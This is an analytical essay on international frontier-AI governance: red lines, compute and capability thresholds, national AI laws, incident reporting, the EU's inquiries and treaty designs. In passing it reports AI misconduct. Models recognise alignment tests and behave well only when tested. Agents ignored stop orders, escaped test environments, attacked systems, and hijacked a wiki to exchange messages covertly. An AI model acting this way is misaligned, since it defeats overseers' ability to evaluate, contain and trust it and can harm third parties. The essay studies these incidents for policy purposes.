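Critics objected that this left the call with almost no content. To them, a red line is a clear trigger for drastic action, and few of the examples include such a trigger. A ban on AI that threatens many people's jobs would fit the same format, although many signatories would presumably oppose it. The critics also predicted that signatories would clash later, when they discovered that they wanted different policies.

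One of the organisers replied that including a specific red line would probably have made the project fail, because even the core team was unsure how to word one. The organisers wanted scientists and diplomats to negotiate the wording, and suggested that a technical body could define the exact limits and revise them as knowledge improved. They also argued that a limit can be useful even if its number is somewhat arbitrary, as with the accident rates that regulators accept for aircraft.

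This is a reasonable defence of the call as a way to attract attention and get governments to negotiate. But the critics are right that the signatures show only that many prominent people want some international limits, not that they agree on any particular one. Sunstein's point about abstract principles applies here, because the hard part of the negotiation is still to come.

The campaign has since held six workshops in five countries. It reports that the same six subjects came up each time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* presents this as a sign of possible convergence. The evidence is fairly weak, since the participants had chosen to attend workshops on red lines, and agreeing on subjects is easier than agreeing on limits. The list also mixes the global and local levels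 of the framework, because countries could handle much of the work on children's safety through local rules.

The deadline was probably never realistic. Even the campaign's own plan for the end of 2026 was more modest than the text people signed. The campaign hoped that by then a UN General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations, or that a group of willing states would launch them. In early December, governments still had no enforceable agreement on red lines, and the leaders' September call and the proposed Manchester Compact are not binding. According to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026), António Guterres asked countries in November to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. Even if they finish on time, the framework will arrive almost a year after the original deadline.

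### The thresholds promised at Seoul

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop shared thresholds at which frontier AI would pose severe risks without adequate safeguards. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they planned to have proposals ready for discussion before the next summit, in France. The United States signed the agreement, but China, which took part in the summit, did not.

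The ministers identified two AI abilities that could pose severe risks. One was giving meaningful help to non-state groups that want chemical or biological weapons. The other was evading human oversight, for example through deception or by replicating without human help.

Neither description is precise enough to serve as a threshold. A model might raise a novice's chance of making a pathogen from 1% to 2%, or from 1% to 20%, and the ministers did not say which increase would count as meaningful. They also did not specify who would run the test or who would count as a novice.

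The French summit in February 2025 produced no shared thresholds, and none had followed by December 2026. The Red Lines campaign still lists them as a next step. The ministers had committed only to preparing proposals for discussion, so no government broke a legal duty when the work stalled.

The companies' commitments produced more. At Seoul, sixteen developers promised to publish frameworks for measuring severe risks, and several leading ones have set thresholds. Under its framework, for instance, OpenAI would stop developing a model with critical cyberattack abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. But each company sets its own thresholds and can revise them, so two developers could test equally dangerous models and only one might have to stop. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* therefore proposes harmonising and strengthening the companies' definitions. This would give negotiators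 a draft to work from, but it would also let the companies bound by the rules shape that draft.

### Why computing-power thresholds age

Training computation avoids many of these arguments because it is a number. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that it is an objective measure that lets governments step in early, while ability tests miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), 10^26 operations has become a standard threshold for extra scrutiny. Governments use the figure as a proxy for what a model can do, but the relationship between computation and ability keeps changing.

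Developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed falls by a factor of r each year, a model that takes C operations to train today will take C ÷ r^t after t years. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) uses an older estimate that r is three. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25, in two years. A law with a threshold of 10^26 operations will then no longer apply to it, even though it will be just as dangerous.

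Newer estimates are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models on a single scale of ability based on their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then estimated how much less computation newer models needed to reach the same level. Their central estimate was a sixfold reduction a year, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The table applies these rates to a model that takes 10^26 operations today.

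| Yearly fall in computation needed | Operations needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 10-fold | 10^25 | 10^24 |
| 50-fold | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 |

The range is wide because companies often keep their training computation secret and few benchmarks stay useful for long. Some of the measured gains also come from better training data, or from methods that save much more computation in large training runs than in small ones. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher estimate. It tracks the least computation that any model has needed to reach a given score. Catch-up progress is the relevant measure for a common minimum because it determines how soon a dangerous ability spreads beyond the developers that governments already watch.

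A fixed formula for lowering a treaty's threshold every year would soon become useless because the rate of improvement is uncertain. Starting from 10^26, three years of improvement would require a threshold of about 10^25 at a twofold annual rate, but below 10^21 at a fiftyfold rate. An institution would have to revise the threshold as evidence came in. The European Commission can already do this for the EU's threshold without going through the full legislative process.

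The drafters also need to decide what the threshold is for, because that determines whether it should rise or fall. CFG's threshold was meant to rise, because it was aimed at models whose abilities nobody yet knew. A threshold meant to catch a specific ability has to fall as training becomes more efficient. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that if efficiency keeps improving, a single consumer graphics chip might eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and governments could no longer rely on monitoring computation.

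*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes three ways some developers can get round a threshold without waiting for efficiency to improve. They can let a model compute for longer when it answers a question, which improves the answers without adding to the training computation. They can use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Or they can fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the computation used to train it originally. The paper quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who considers fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

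Limits on computation become outdated as AI methods become more efficient, but they may slow this somewhat, because researchers need large computers to develop such methods. Barnett doesn't expect this to be enough and would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. That restriction is a lot to include in a common minimum, and countries that value scientific freedom would have good reason to resist it.

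### Thresholds based on ability

Efficiency gains don't affect a threshold based on what a model can do. If a model can guide a novice through making a pandemic pathogen, the duties apply whether its developer used 10^26 operations or 10^23 to train it. Governments would also exempt large models that turn out to lack this ability.

However, the developer can run the final test only once the model exists, and by then a thief may be able to steal it. Barnett points out that the largest open models take up only about a terabyte and that a country could never prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous one. Testing at intervals during training would help, but the model could still gain a dangerous ability between tests.

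Tests also become outdated. Ho and colleagues note that most AI benchmarks are useful for only months or years before models score too highly for the results to distinguish between them. A newer problem is that models can recognise tests. *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026) used AI agents to examine 19 tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to distinguish the two kinds, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model that detects an alignment test might behave well only during the test, so good results are weaker evidence of alignment than they used to be.

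Capability tests have a different weakness. They can show that a model has an ability, but a low score may only mean that the testers prompted it badly or gave up too soon. Two national laboratories could therefore test the same model and disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold. A common minimum based on ability would need to specify the test, how much effort the testers must make, the tools the model may use and the passing score.

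In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (November 2026) proposed pretraining loss as a different basis for shared safety standards. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text before later training turns it into an assistant. Better methods and data reduce the loss, so a limit on it would capture efficiency gains that a limit on computation misses. Under the proposal, each developer would stop at an agreed level until it could better understand and monitor its models. In reply, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

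A limit on loss would also become less effective over time. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that open-weight reasoning models with the same loss still improved about half as fast as the best open models did, because of gains outside pretraining. If closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Developers may also reach any cap sooner than expected. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Those figures measure how well models predict OpenAI's own code, so a limit for several companies would first need a shared test set that none of them had trained on.

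Each measure misses something, so a common minimum would work better if it combined them. It could require developers to report any training run above a fairly low computation threshold before the run starts, and use ability tests to decide which models need strict safeguards. The duties for a covered model could extend to any model a developer distils or fine-tunes from it, which would close two of the gaps in a computation threshold. Small projects that train a model from scratch would still escape the reporting rule. A ban on conduct such as letting a system copy itself without permission would apply to them, but a regulator would have to find these projects to enforce it.

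## What national and regional AI laws already require

Local laws already provide part of a common minimum. The European Union, California, New York and South Korea all require developers of the largest models to manage severe risks. China addresses some of the same risks through rules on public AI services and cybersecurity. But these laws cover different models, set very different penalties, and share no limit on a specific dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen.

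### Five sets of rules and one set of guidelines

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such risk. Providers must test these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply. Its safety chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, names four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. Signatories must normally give the EU's AI Office a full report on each model by the time they put it on the market.

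California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and send California summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Before passing the bill, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

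New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. An early State Senate text would have let the attorney general see each developer's unredacted safety protocol on request. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, though New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers far more than frontier AI. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life, set up a system for responding to accidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

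China has no single AI law. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require companies to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before launching a public service that could influence opinion. China addresses loss of control and misuse for weapons mainly in its AI Safety Governance Framework, nonbinding guidance for companies that was updated in September 2025.

Singapore relies on guidance for frontier AI. Its government publishes model frameworks for generative AI and agents that recommend testing, human accountability and incident reporting, but developers are not legally required to follow them. Singapore does legislate against local harms it considers pressing. In 2024, its parliament banned deepfakes of election candidates during the campaign period.

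| Jurisdiction | Threshold | Duties for severe risks | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Test, reduce risks, secure the model, report incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | AI Office of the European Commission |
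| California | 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, assess internal use, report incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | Attorney General |
| New York (from January 2027) | 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Attorney General, with an office in the Department of Financial Services |
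| South Korea | 10^26 operations, plus criteria set by the ministry | Assess and reduce risks, prepare for accidents, report results | No fixed number of days | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| China | No computing threshold; public services that could influence opinion | Security assessment and filing before launch; voluntary framework for catastrophic risks | 1 to 4 hours for larger cybersecurity incidents | 10 million yuan under the Cybersecurity Law | Cyberspace Administration of China |
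| Singapore | None | Voluntary testing and reporting | None | None | None |

### What the laws have in common

The EU, California and New York all require AI developers to write their own plan for measuring and limiting severe risks, follow it, and tell the government when something goes seriously wrong. South Korea's law is similar but makes less of the plan public.

This method lets governments regulate before anyone agrees on exact limits, but, like the companies' voluntary frameworks, it lets each company write its own criteria for acceptable risk. This is true even of the EU code, which requires signatories to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable and document the tests behind the decision. The Georgetown research centre CSET judged that the code sets a minimum standard "far beyond current industry practices" if enough companies adopt it.

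The thresholds overlap only partly. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would face the EU's strictest duties but none of the frontier duties in California, New York or South Korea. All four thresholds will also cover less as training becomes more efficient. The California Legislature requires a yearly review of the state's definitions from 2027, but the review leads only to recommendations.

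The penalties differ far more than the duties. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation and about 75,000 times South Korea's. A developer that obeyed the law only to avoid fines would have little reason to delay a profitable model in California or South Korea. Developers may care more about publicity and lawsuits, which makes the duty to publish a safety framework more important than the small fine suggests.

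A common minimum would need at least two things that these laws mostly lack: a limit that applies equally to every developer, and a power to keep a dangerous model off the market. The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and China can block the launch of a public AI service, though its reviews focus on content. California's law gives no equivalent power.

### Differences with local reasons

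Many of the other differences are what a two-level framework would expect, because they reflect disagreements about how people should live.

National AI laws differ most clearly on speech. China requires generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and to keep out content that the state prohibits. American courts would strike down a law like that, and they have blocked much milder ones. In 2025 a federal judge rejected two California laws against election deepfakes, one for restricting constitutionally protected speech and the other for conflicting with a federal law that shields platforms. A treaty requiring every country to ban election deepfakes would therefore conflict with the US Constitution.

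Labelling rules are more alike. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required chatbots to tell people they are talking to an AI system, deepfakes to be labelled, and AI-generated content to carry machine-readable marks. More than 180 organisations have signed a separate code on how to do this, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). China has required both visible and hidden labels since September 2025, and South Korea's Basic Act also requires labels. Companies would save money if all three accepted the same hidden mark. That is a reason to set a technical standard, but not to add labelling to the common minimum, because a missing label can mislead voters or consumers without endangering humanity.

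EU law requires providers of general-purpose models to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. China's rules on training data focus on lawful sources and data security. The EU's AI Act treats software that screens job applicants as high-risk, while New York City requires a yearly bias audit of such software. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules until 2 December 2027, as the European Commission noted when it announced the start of enforcement. The delay affects job seekers in Europe, but it doesn't weaken anyone's protection against dangerous frontier models, because the rules for those models stayed on schedule.

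The EU has in effect built a two-level framework. The AI Office supervises the most capable models for all 27 member states, while national authorities handle most other AI systems. This shows that the division can work in law. It is weaker evidence that the same division would work worldwide, because EU members share a court that can settle disputes and countries in general do not.

### One incident, three reports

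Suppose a Californian developer sells a frontier model in the EU and New York. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February 2027, its staff discover that an agent running on the model has ignored instructions to stop and broken into a hospital's computers in France. A patient was injured when equipment failed over the weekend, though the hospital is now running normally. The developer has signed the EU code and has enough revenue to count as a large developer in both California and New York. For simplicity, all the deadlines run from the moment of discovery.

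The developer must report to New York by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 February. The EU code allows five days for a serious cyberattack, so the EU report is due on Saturday 6 February. California allows 15 days, until Tuesday 16 February. If the attack had permanently disrupted the hospital, the EU deadline would have been Wednesday 3 February. If patients had still been in imminent danger, California would have required the developer to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

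The reports also differ in content. California's form requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, according to the text of the statute on the legal research site Counsel Stack. The first report to the EU must also explain the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in them and the developer's response. The developer must then update it at least every four weeks and send a final report, with an analysis of the causes, within 60 days of resolving the incident. If resolving the incident takes ten weeks, the developer will send four reports to the EU and one each to New York and California, for a total of six.

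For a company of this size, the paperwork costs little. The larger burden is that the people who understand the incident best have to write the reports while they are still trying to contain it, and the first accounts will probably include mistakes. In the real attack on Hugging Face in July, the agent carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and the company later had to reconstruct what happened from more than 17,000 records, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A developer that tells New York on Thursday that the hospital's own software was at fault might have to tell California the opposite 12 days later. Because its lawyers will expect this, they may advise it to say as little as possible in the first report, which is the one regulators need most urgently.

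No regulator is guaranteed to see all the reports, either. California's law lets officials send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign regulators. If two developers had similar accidents on different continents, each government might treat its own case as isolated.

If nobody were hurt, the EU deadline would still apply, because the code covers a serious cyberattack whether or not it injures anyone, but California might receive no report at all. According to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight (2025), loss of control counts as a critical safety incident in California only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can also count, but only outside testing and only if this significantly increases catastrophic risk. The July incidents happened during tests and caused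 no reported injuries, so California's reporting duty may not have covered them, even though both developers are based in the state.

A later case shows that the starting point of a deadline can matter more than its length. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages. OpenAI has reported the incident to the Commission, which wouldn't reveal when the report arrived. Under the EU code, the deadline runs from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. A company that monitors its agents badly may therefore notice an incident months late and still report it on time.

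California's law already contains a partial remedy for overlapping reporting rules. The state can accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict, and a developer that chooses to follow the federal rule but breaks it also breaks California's law. The clause doesn't cover EU or New York rules. Governments could extend this approach by recognizing each other's rules, or they could agree on one short first report that goes to all of them, followed by whatever details each wants. They would lose some of the safety of having several regulators examine the same incident independently, unless they shared the report but investigated separately.

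### Washington's attempts to override state laws

The future of the two American laws depends partly on the federal government. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress replace burdensome state rules with a national standard.

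An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act stand unless Congress or a court overrides them. The order can still discourage other states from passing similar laws, since they would risk a lawsuit and the loss of federal money.

Supporters of an override make a serious argument that developers sell the same model in all 50 states, so California shouldn't set policy for Texans, who didn't elect its legislators. Fifty different reporting forms would also multiply the problem in the hospital example. A frontier model's worst effects would cross state borders, which supports part of this case.

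However, that argument supports federal safety duties and doesn't justify removing the state duties without replacing them. Unlike a common minimum, an override would also prevent California from going beyond the national standard. The United States could join a global framework under either arrangement, but if Congress removed the state laws and put nothing in their place, the country would need new legislation before it could enforce even modest shared duties.

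### The EU's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from providers of the most advanced models, get access to the models for testing, order providers to reduce risks, and fine them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The Commission calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and keeps these powers for cases where discussion isn't enough.

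It used them within weeks, sending leading developers requests in August about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the July incidents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites a Euronews report. The subjects included whether the companies run their models in environments the models can't escape.

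Formal investigations may follow. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open them against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Officially, the Commission says only that it has requested information and is assessing the replies. It has also asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU.

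These cases will test whether a regional regulator can supervise developers whose main offices and computers are on another continent. Staffing may be an obstacle. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the Office's planned budget and staff inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A smaller country would have even more trouble hiring enough specialists to check a frontier developer's answers.

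### Does the AI Act cover testing?

The Commission faces a legal difficulty because the AI Act exempts research. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the inquiry raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has said existing rules are adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026), but some lawyers disagree.

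The lawyers' argument starts with Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. A recital, one of the explanatory notes that help courts interpret the Act, adds that the duties for general-purpose models begin once a model is on the market. The July incidents happened during tests, so on this reading the companies may have broken hacking or data protection laws, but not the AI Act.

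*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines the opposing arguments and argues that "putting into service" can include making a system available to the company's own staff. The exemption would then end when internal use begins rather than when the public gets access. The same recital states that a model counts as being on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An agent is such a system because it combines a model with tools and permissions. Article 2(6) separately exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, but on Pistillo's narrow reading, this exemption would not cover work aimed at improving a product.

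This would bring most internal use of frontier AI under the Act, but it doesn't clearly cover the July tests. If a company is testing a system to decide whether its staff can use it, the system is arguably not yet in service. Pistillo accepts that the Act doesn't cover activity before any deployment, and treats how far it covers internal use as an open question.

The Commission has a simpler argument against OpenAI. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, pointed out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI would struggle to describe a test of it as testing before release. But according to Tech Policy Press, two OpenAI models powered the agent that attacked Hugging Face. If the other model was unreleased, the Commission could have a strong case over GPT-5.6 Sol and a weak one over the other model for the same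 attack.

The code of practice helps the Commission only a little. Its signatories promise to track and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which would include testing. However, where the code and the Act define a term differently, the Act's definition prevails, and a voluntary code can't extend the law it explains.

There is good reason to exempt research, since university groups and small laboratories could not do much of their work if every experiment required the paperwork of a commercial launch. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, a 2025 paper for researchers, argues that the Act's exceptions often do not fit how people do AI research, leaving some researchers exposed to rules meant for products.

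But developers test the most capable models before they know what the models can do, and an exemption for all testing would remove the law's protection during those tests. China's 2023 measures leave a similar gap because they do not apply to organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public. A common minimum standard could close the gap by requiring anyone who tests a frontier model to isolate it, monitor it and report any escape. Scientists could still choose their experiments, and the computing threshold would exempt nearly all university research.

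### The Brussels effect

If a large market's rules can spread abroad on their own, countries may need a less extensive treaty. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this spread the Brussels effect in 2012, after noticing that companies around the world follow EU rules on subjects such as chemicals and privacy. A company must meet EU standards for what it sells in Europe, and it often finds it cheaper to make one product for every market than a special version for Europe. Other governments may then copy the rules, partly because their own exporters already follow them.

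Bradford argued that this happens only when the market is large, its regulators are able and willing to set strict rules, and the people or products under those rules cannot easily move elsewhere. Above all, the company must find it difficult or expensive to treat one market differently from the others.

Frontier safety seems to meet that last condition unusually well. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer won't train a separate one for Europe, and the results of pathogen-risk tests done to satisfy the AI Office are equally valid in Brazil. Most leading Western developers have signed the EU code, although Meta refused, according to Euronews (2026). The enforcement record also offers some support, since two American companies have sent the AI Office documents about incidents in their own tests.

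Rules on content and labels are much easier to apply country by country. A company can add a label for users in Paris and leave it out for users in Chicago. The Brussels effect may therefore spread rules against shared dangers more readily than rules on speech or culture. A two-level framework aims for roughly the same division.

Still, the evidence that EU law caused the change is mixed. Several developers had published safety frameworks before the EU's duties applied, partly because they had promised to at Seoul, and the experts who drafted the code could draw on those frameworks. Some apparent European influence may therefore be EU law adopting what American companies already did.

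Laws outside the EU are also weaker evidence of its influence than they first appear. South Korea's Basic Act, like the EU's Act, places stricter duties on AI systems that have a greater effect on people's lives and rights. But South Korea, California and New York all chose a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. New York amended its law to follow California's, which suggests that California may have influenced it more than the EU did. Canada's proposed AI law, which had much in common with the EU's, lapsed in January 2025. The EU has also postponed part of its Act, which makes that part less attractive as a model.

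Companies can also respond to strict rules by keeping products out of a market. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU, citing uncertainty over European regulation. A developer will stay in Europe as long as it earns more there than it loses by complying. If it makes €2 billion a year there, it will accept €100 million in testing costs. But if European rules would delay its releases everywhere and cost it €3 billion in lost sales, it would do better to release elsewhere first and in Europe later.

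The effect is weakest where the danger doesn't depend on sales in Europe. No Chinese developer was among the code's first signatories in August 2025, and a company that sells mainly at home has little to lose by ignoring it. The EU also can't use access to its market to pressure a military programme, or a developer that keeps its best model for its own research outside Europe, because neither needs customers. The countries where they operate would have to regulate them.

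## Treaty designs that leave implementation to states

A treaty could require those countries to regulate their developers without dictating the wording of their laws. Governments have used four such designs in other fields: a framework convention with protocols, common standards with audits, peer review backed by market pressure, and mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's tests or certificates as equal to its own. Under all four, each country passes and enforces its own laws. The designs differ in how much governments decide together and in what a country risks if it doesn't comply.

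| Design | Fixed centrally | Left to states | If a state falls short | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention with protocols: ozone | Which chemicals to cut, how far and by when | Licences, taxes, bans and penalties | Help, then cautions and possible loss of trading rights | Nearly 100 chemicals almost eliminated |
| Convention with protocols: climate (Paris) | A temperature goal and a duty to submit and report on plans | The size of the cuts and the means | Criticism from others | Fossil carbon dioxide emissions about 75% higher in 2024 than in 1990 |
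| Standards with audits: aviation | Safety standards and the audit method | Licensing and inspection | Other states may refuse its airlines | Nearly every state takes part; the effect on accidents is hard to isolate |
| Peer review: money laundering | Recommendations and the evaluation method | Laws, policing and bank supervision | A place on a public list | Many changes in law; the effect on crime is unclear |
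| Mutual recognition | The terms for accepting certificates | Testing and certification | Partners stop accepting its certificates | Less duplicate testing; little evidence about safety |

### Ozone and climate

In the 1985 Vienna Convention, governments agreed to protect the ozone layer, which shields people from the sun's ultraviolet rays, and to share research about it, but they did not limit any chemical. Two years later, the parties to the Montreal Protocol promised to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in refrigerators and foams, over about 12 years. Only 24 countries and the European Community signed at first. The parties later amended the protocol five times to add chemicals and adjusted it six times to speed up the cuts. Every country has now joined, and the ozone layer is on course to recover by about 2066.

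*The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* sets each country's limits as a share of its past production and consumption. A country that consumed 10,000 tonnes of CFCs in the base year could consume up to 5,000 tonnes after a 50% cut, and its government chose whether to meet that limit through licences, taxes or a ban. The protocol also lets parties "take more stringent measures", so its limits work as a common minimum standard.

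A country that misses a limit has to explain itself to a committee of other parties. The parties usually offer help first, and richer countries pay into a fund that covers developing countries' costs of switching to substitutes. If help fails, the parties can issue a caution or suspend the country's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in the controlled chemicals. Parties also may not trade in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so countries that stayed out lost more customers and suppliers as others joined.

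Climate negotiators copied the structure without most of the enforcement. The 1992 UN climate convention set a general aim. Its first protocol, agreed in Kyoto in 1997, limited only developed countries' emissions and took more than seven years to enter into force. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, every country sets its own target and reports its progress, but is not legally required to meet the target. The United States left the agreement in January 2026 without penalty.

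Emissions have risen since 1990, but they might have risen further without these agreements. Forecasts of warming by the end of the century have fallen from at least 4°C to around 3°C, though cheaper solar and wind power probably explains part of the drop.

Barrett (2024) emphasises that countries can enforce the Montreal Protocol's legally binding duties through trade, while the promises they make at climate conferences are voluntary. Barrett would spend less effort on conferences that need unanimous support and more on binding agreements for narrow but important industries.

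The technology also mattered, because a few companies made most CFCs and could sell substitutes, whereas fossil fuels power most of the world economy. Frontier AI also has few producers, but governments expect far more wealth and power from it than they did from CFCs. A protocol that blocked only the release of models with specific dangerous abilities would resemble the Montreal Protocol more than a general limit on AI would, because developers could still sell their models after adding adequate safeguards.

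### Aviation standards and the right to declare a difference

The 1944 Chicago Convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 members. ICAO adopts common standards for pilots, aircraft and airports. Each country writes the standards into its own law, licenses its own pilots and inspects its own airlines. ICAO audits each country's laws and regulator, but not its airlines.

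A country doesn't have to adopt every standard. Under Article 38 of the convention, a government that finds a standard impracticable, or keeps a rule that differs from it, must notify ICAO immediately. When ICAO amends a standard, a government that won't change its rule to match has 60 days to declare the difference. ICAO then informs the other members. A small country might declare, for example, that it trains air traffic controllers under older requirements, and foreign airlines could consider this when planning flights there.

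A member can legally declare a difference, but other countries may refuse its certificates and licences if its requirements are less strict than ICAO's minimum standards.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) publishes the results of its safety audits but shares its security audits only among members, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Members can suspend a country's voting power and could in principle seek UN sanctions. The more immediate pressure comes from other countries' regulators. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration checks other countries against ICAO standards and can bar the airlines of a country that fails. Regulators can also act on their own when something goes wrong. In 2015, Britain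 stopped all flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh after a charter flight from there crashed.

Some countries fall short because they lack expertise. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there, and three other countries donated courses. Kyrgyzstan resolved the safety concern.

Flying is far safer than it was in 1944, but it is hard to separate the effect of the standards from the effect of better engines, instruments and weather forecasts. The audits measure whether a country can supervise its airlines, not how many accidents that supervision prevents.

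For AI, letting governments declare differences from any part of the common minimum would be risky. An airport can turn away an aircraft from a country with weak inspections, but border officials can't stop an open-weight model after its release, and other countries might learn of the danger too late. A treaty could require every government to test frontier models while letting each declare differences in how it tests them.

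### Peer review and public lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of governments that works against money laundering and terrorist financing, sets standards through recommendations rather than a treaty, and countries turn these into law. Officials from other countries then evaluate each country's laws and whether they work in practice. FATF judges effectiveness against 11 outcomes, so a country can pass every recommended law and still get a poor result if its police don't investigate suspicious transfers.

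Countries with serious weaknesses go on a public "grey list" or, in the worst cases, a "black list". Banks elsewhere tend to examine payments from a listed country more closely, which makes those payments slower and more expensive. This gives the country's companies a reason to press their government for reform.

Many governments have changed their laws to get off a FATF list or stay off one. It is much harder to establish whether criminals launder less money as a result, because they hide the amounts. The lists also raise a problem of fairness. Only about 40 governments and regional bodies belong to FATF, but it expects the rest of the world to follow its recommendations, and foreign banks may respond to a listing by dropping honest customers along with criminals.

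An AI version could catch a weakness that an audit of laws alone would miss. A government might require tests for pathogen risk but employ nobody able to judge the results. Evaluators could give the regulator a model with a known dangerous ability and see whether the staff detected that ability. If they didn't, cloud providers, insurers and foreign customers might become more cautious about models from that country. However, this pressure would have little effect on a country whose developers didn't need foreign customers or suppliers.

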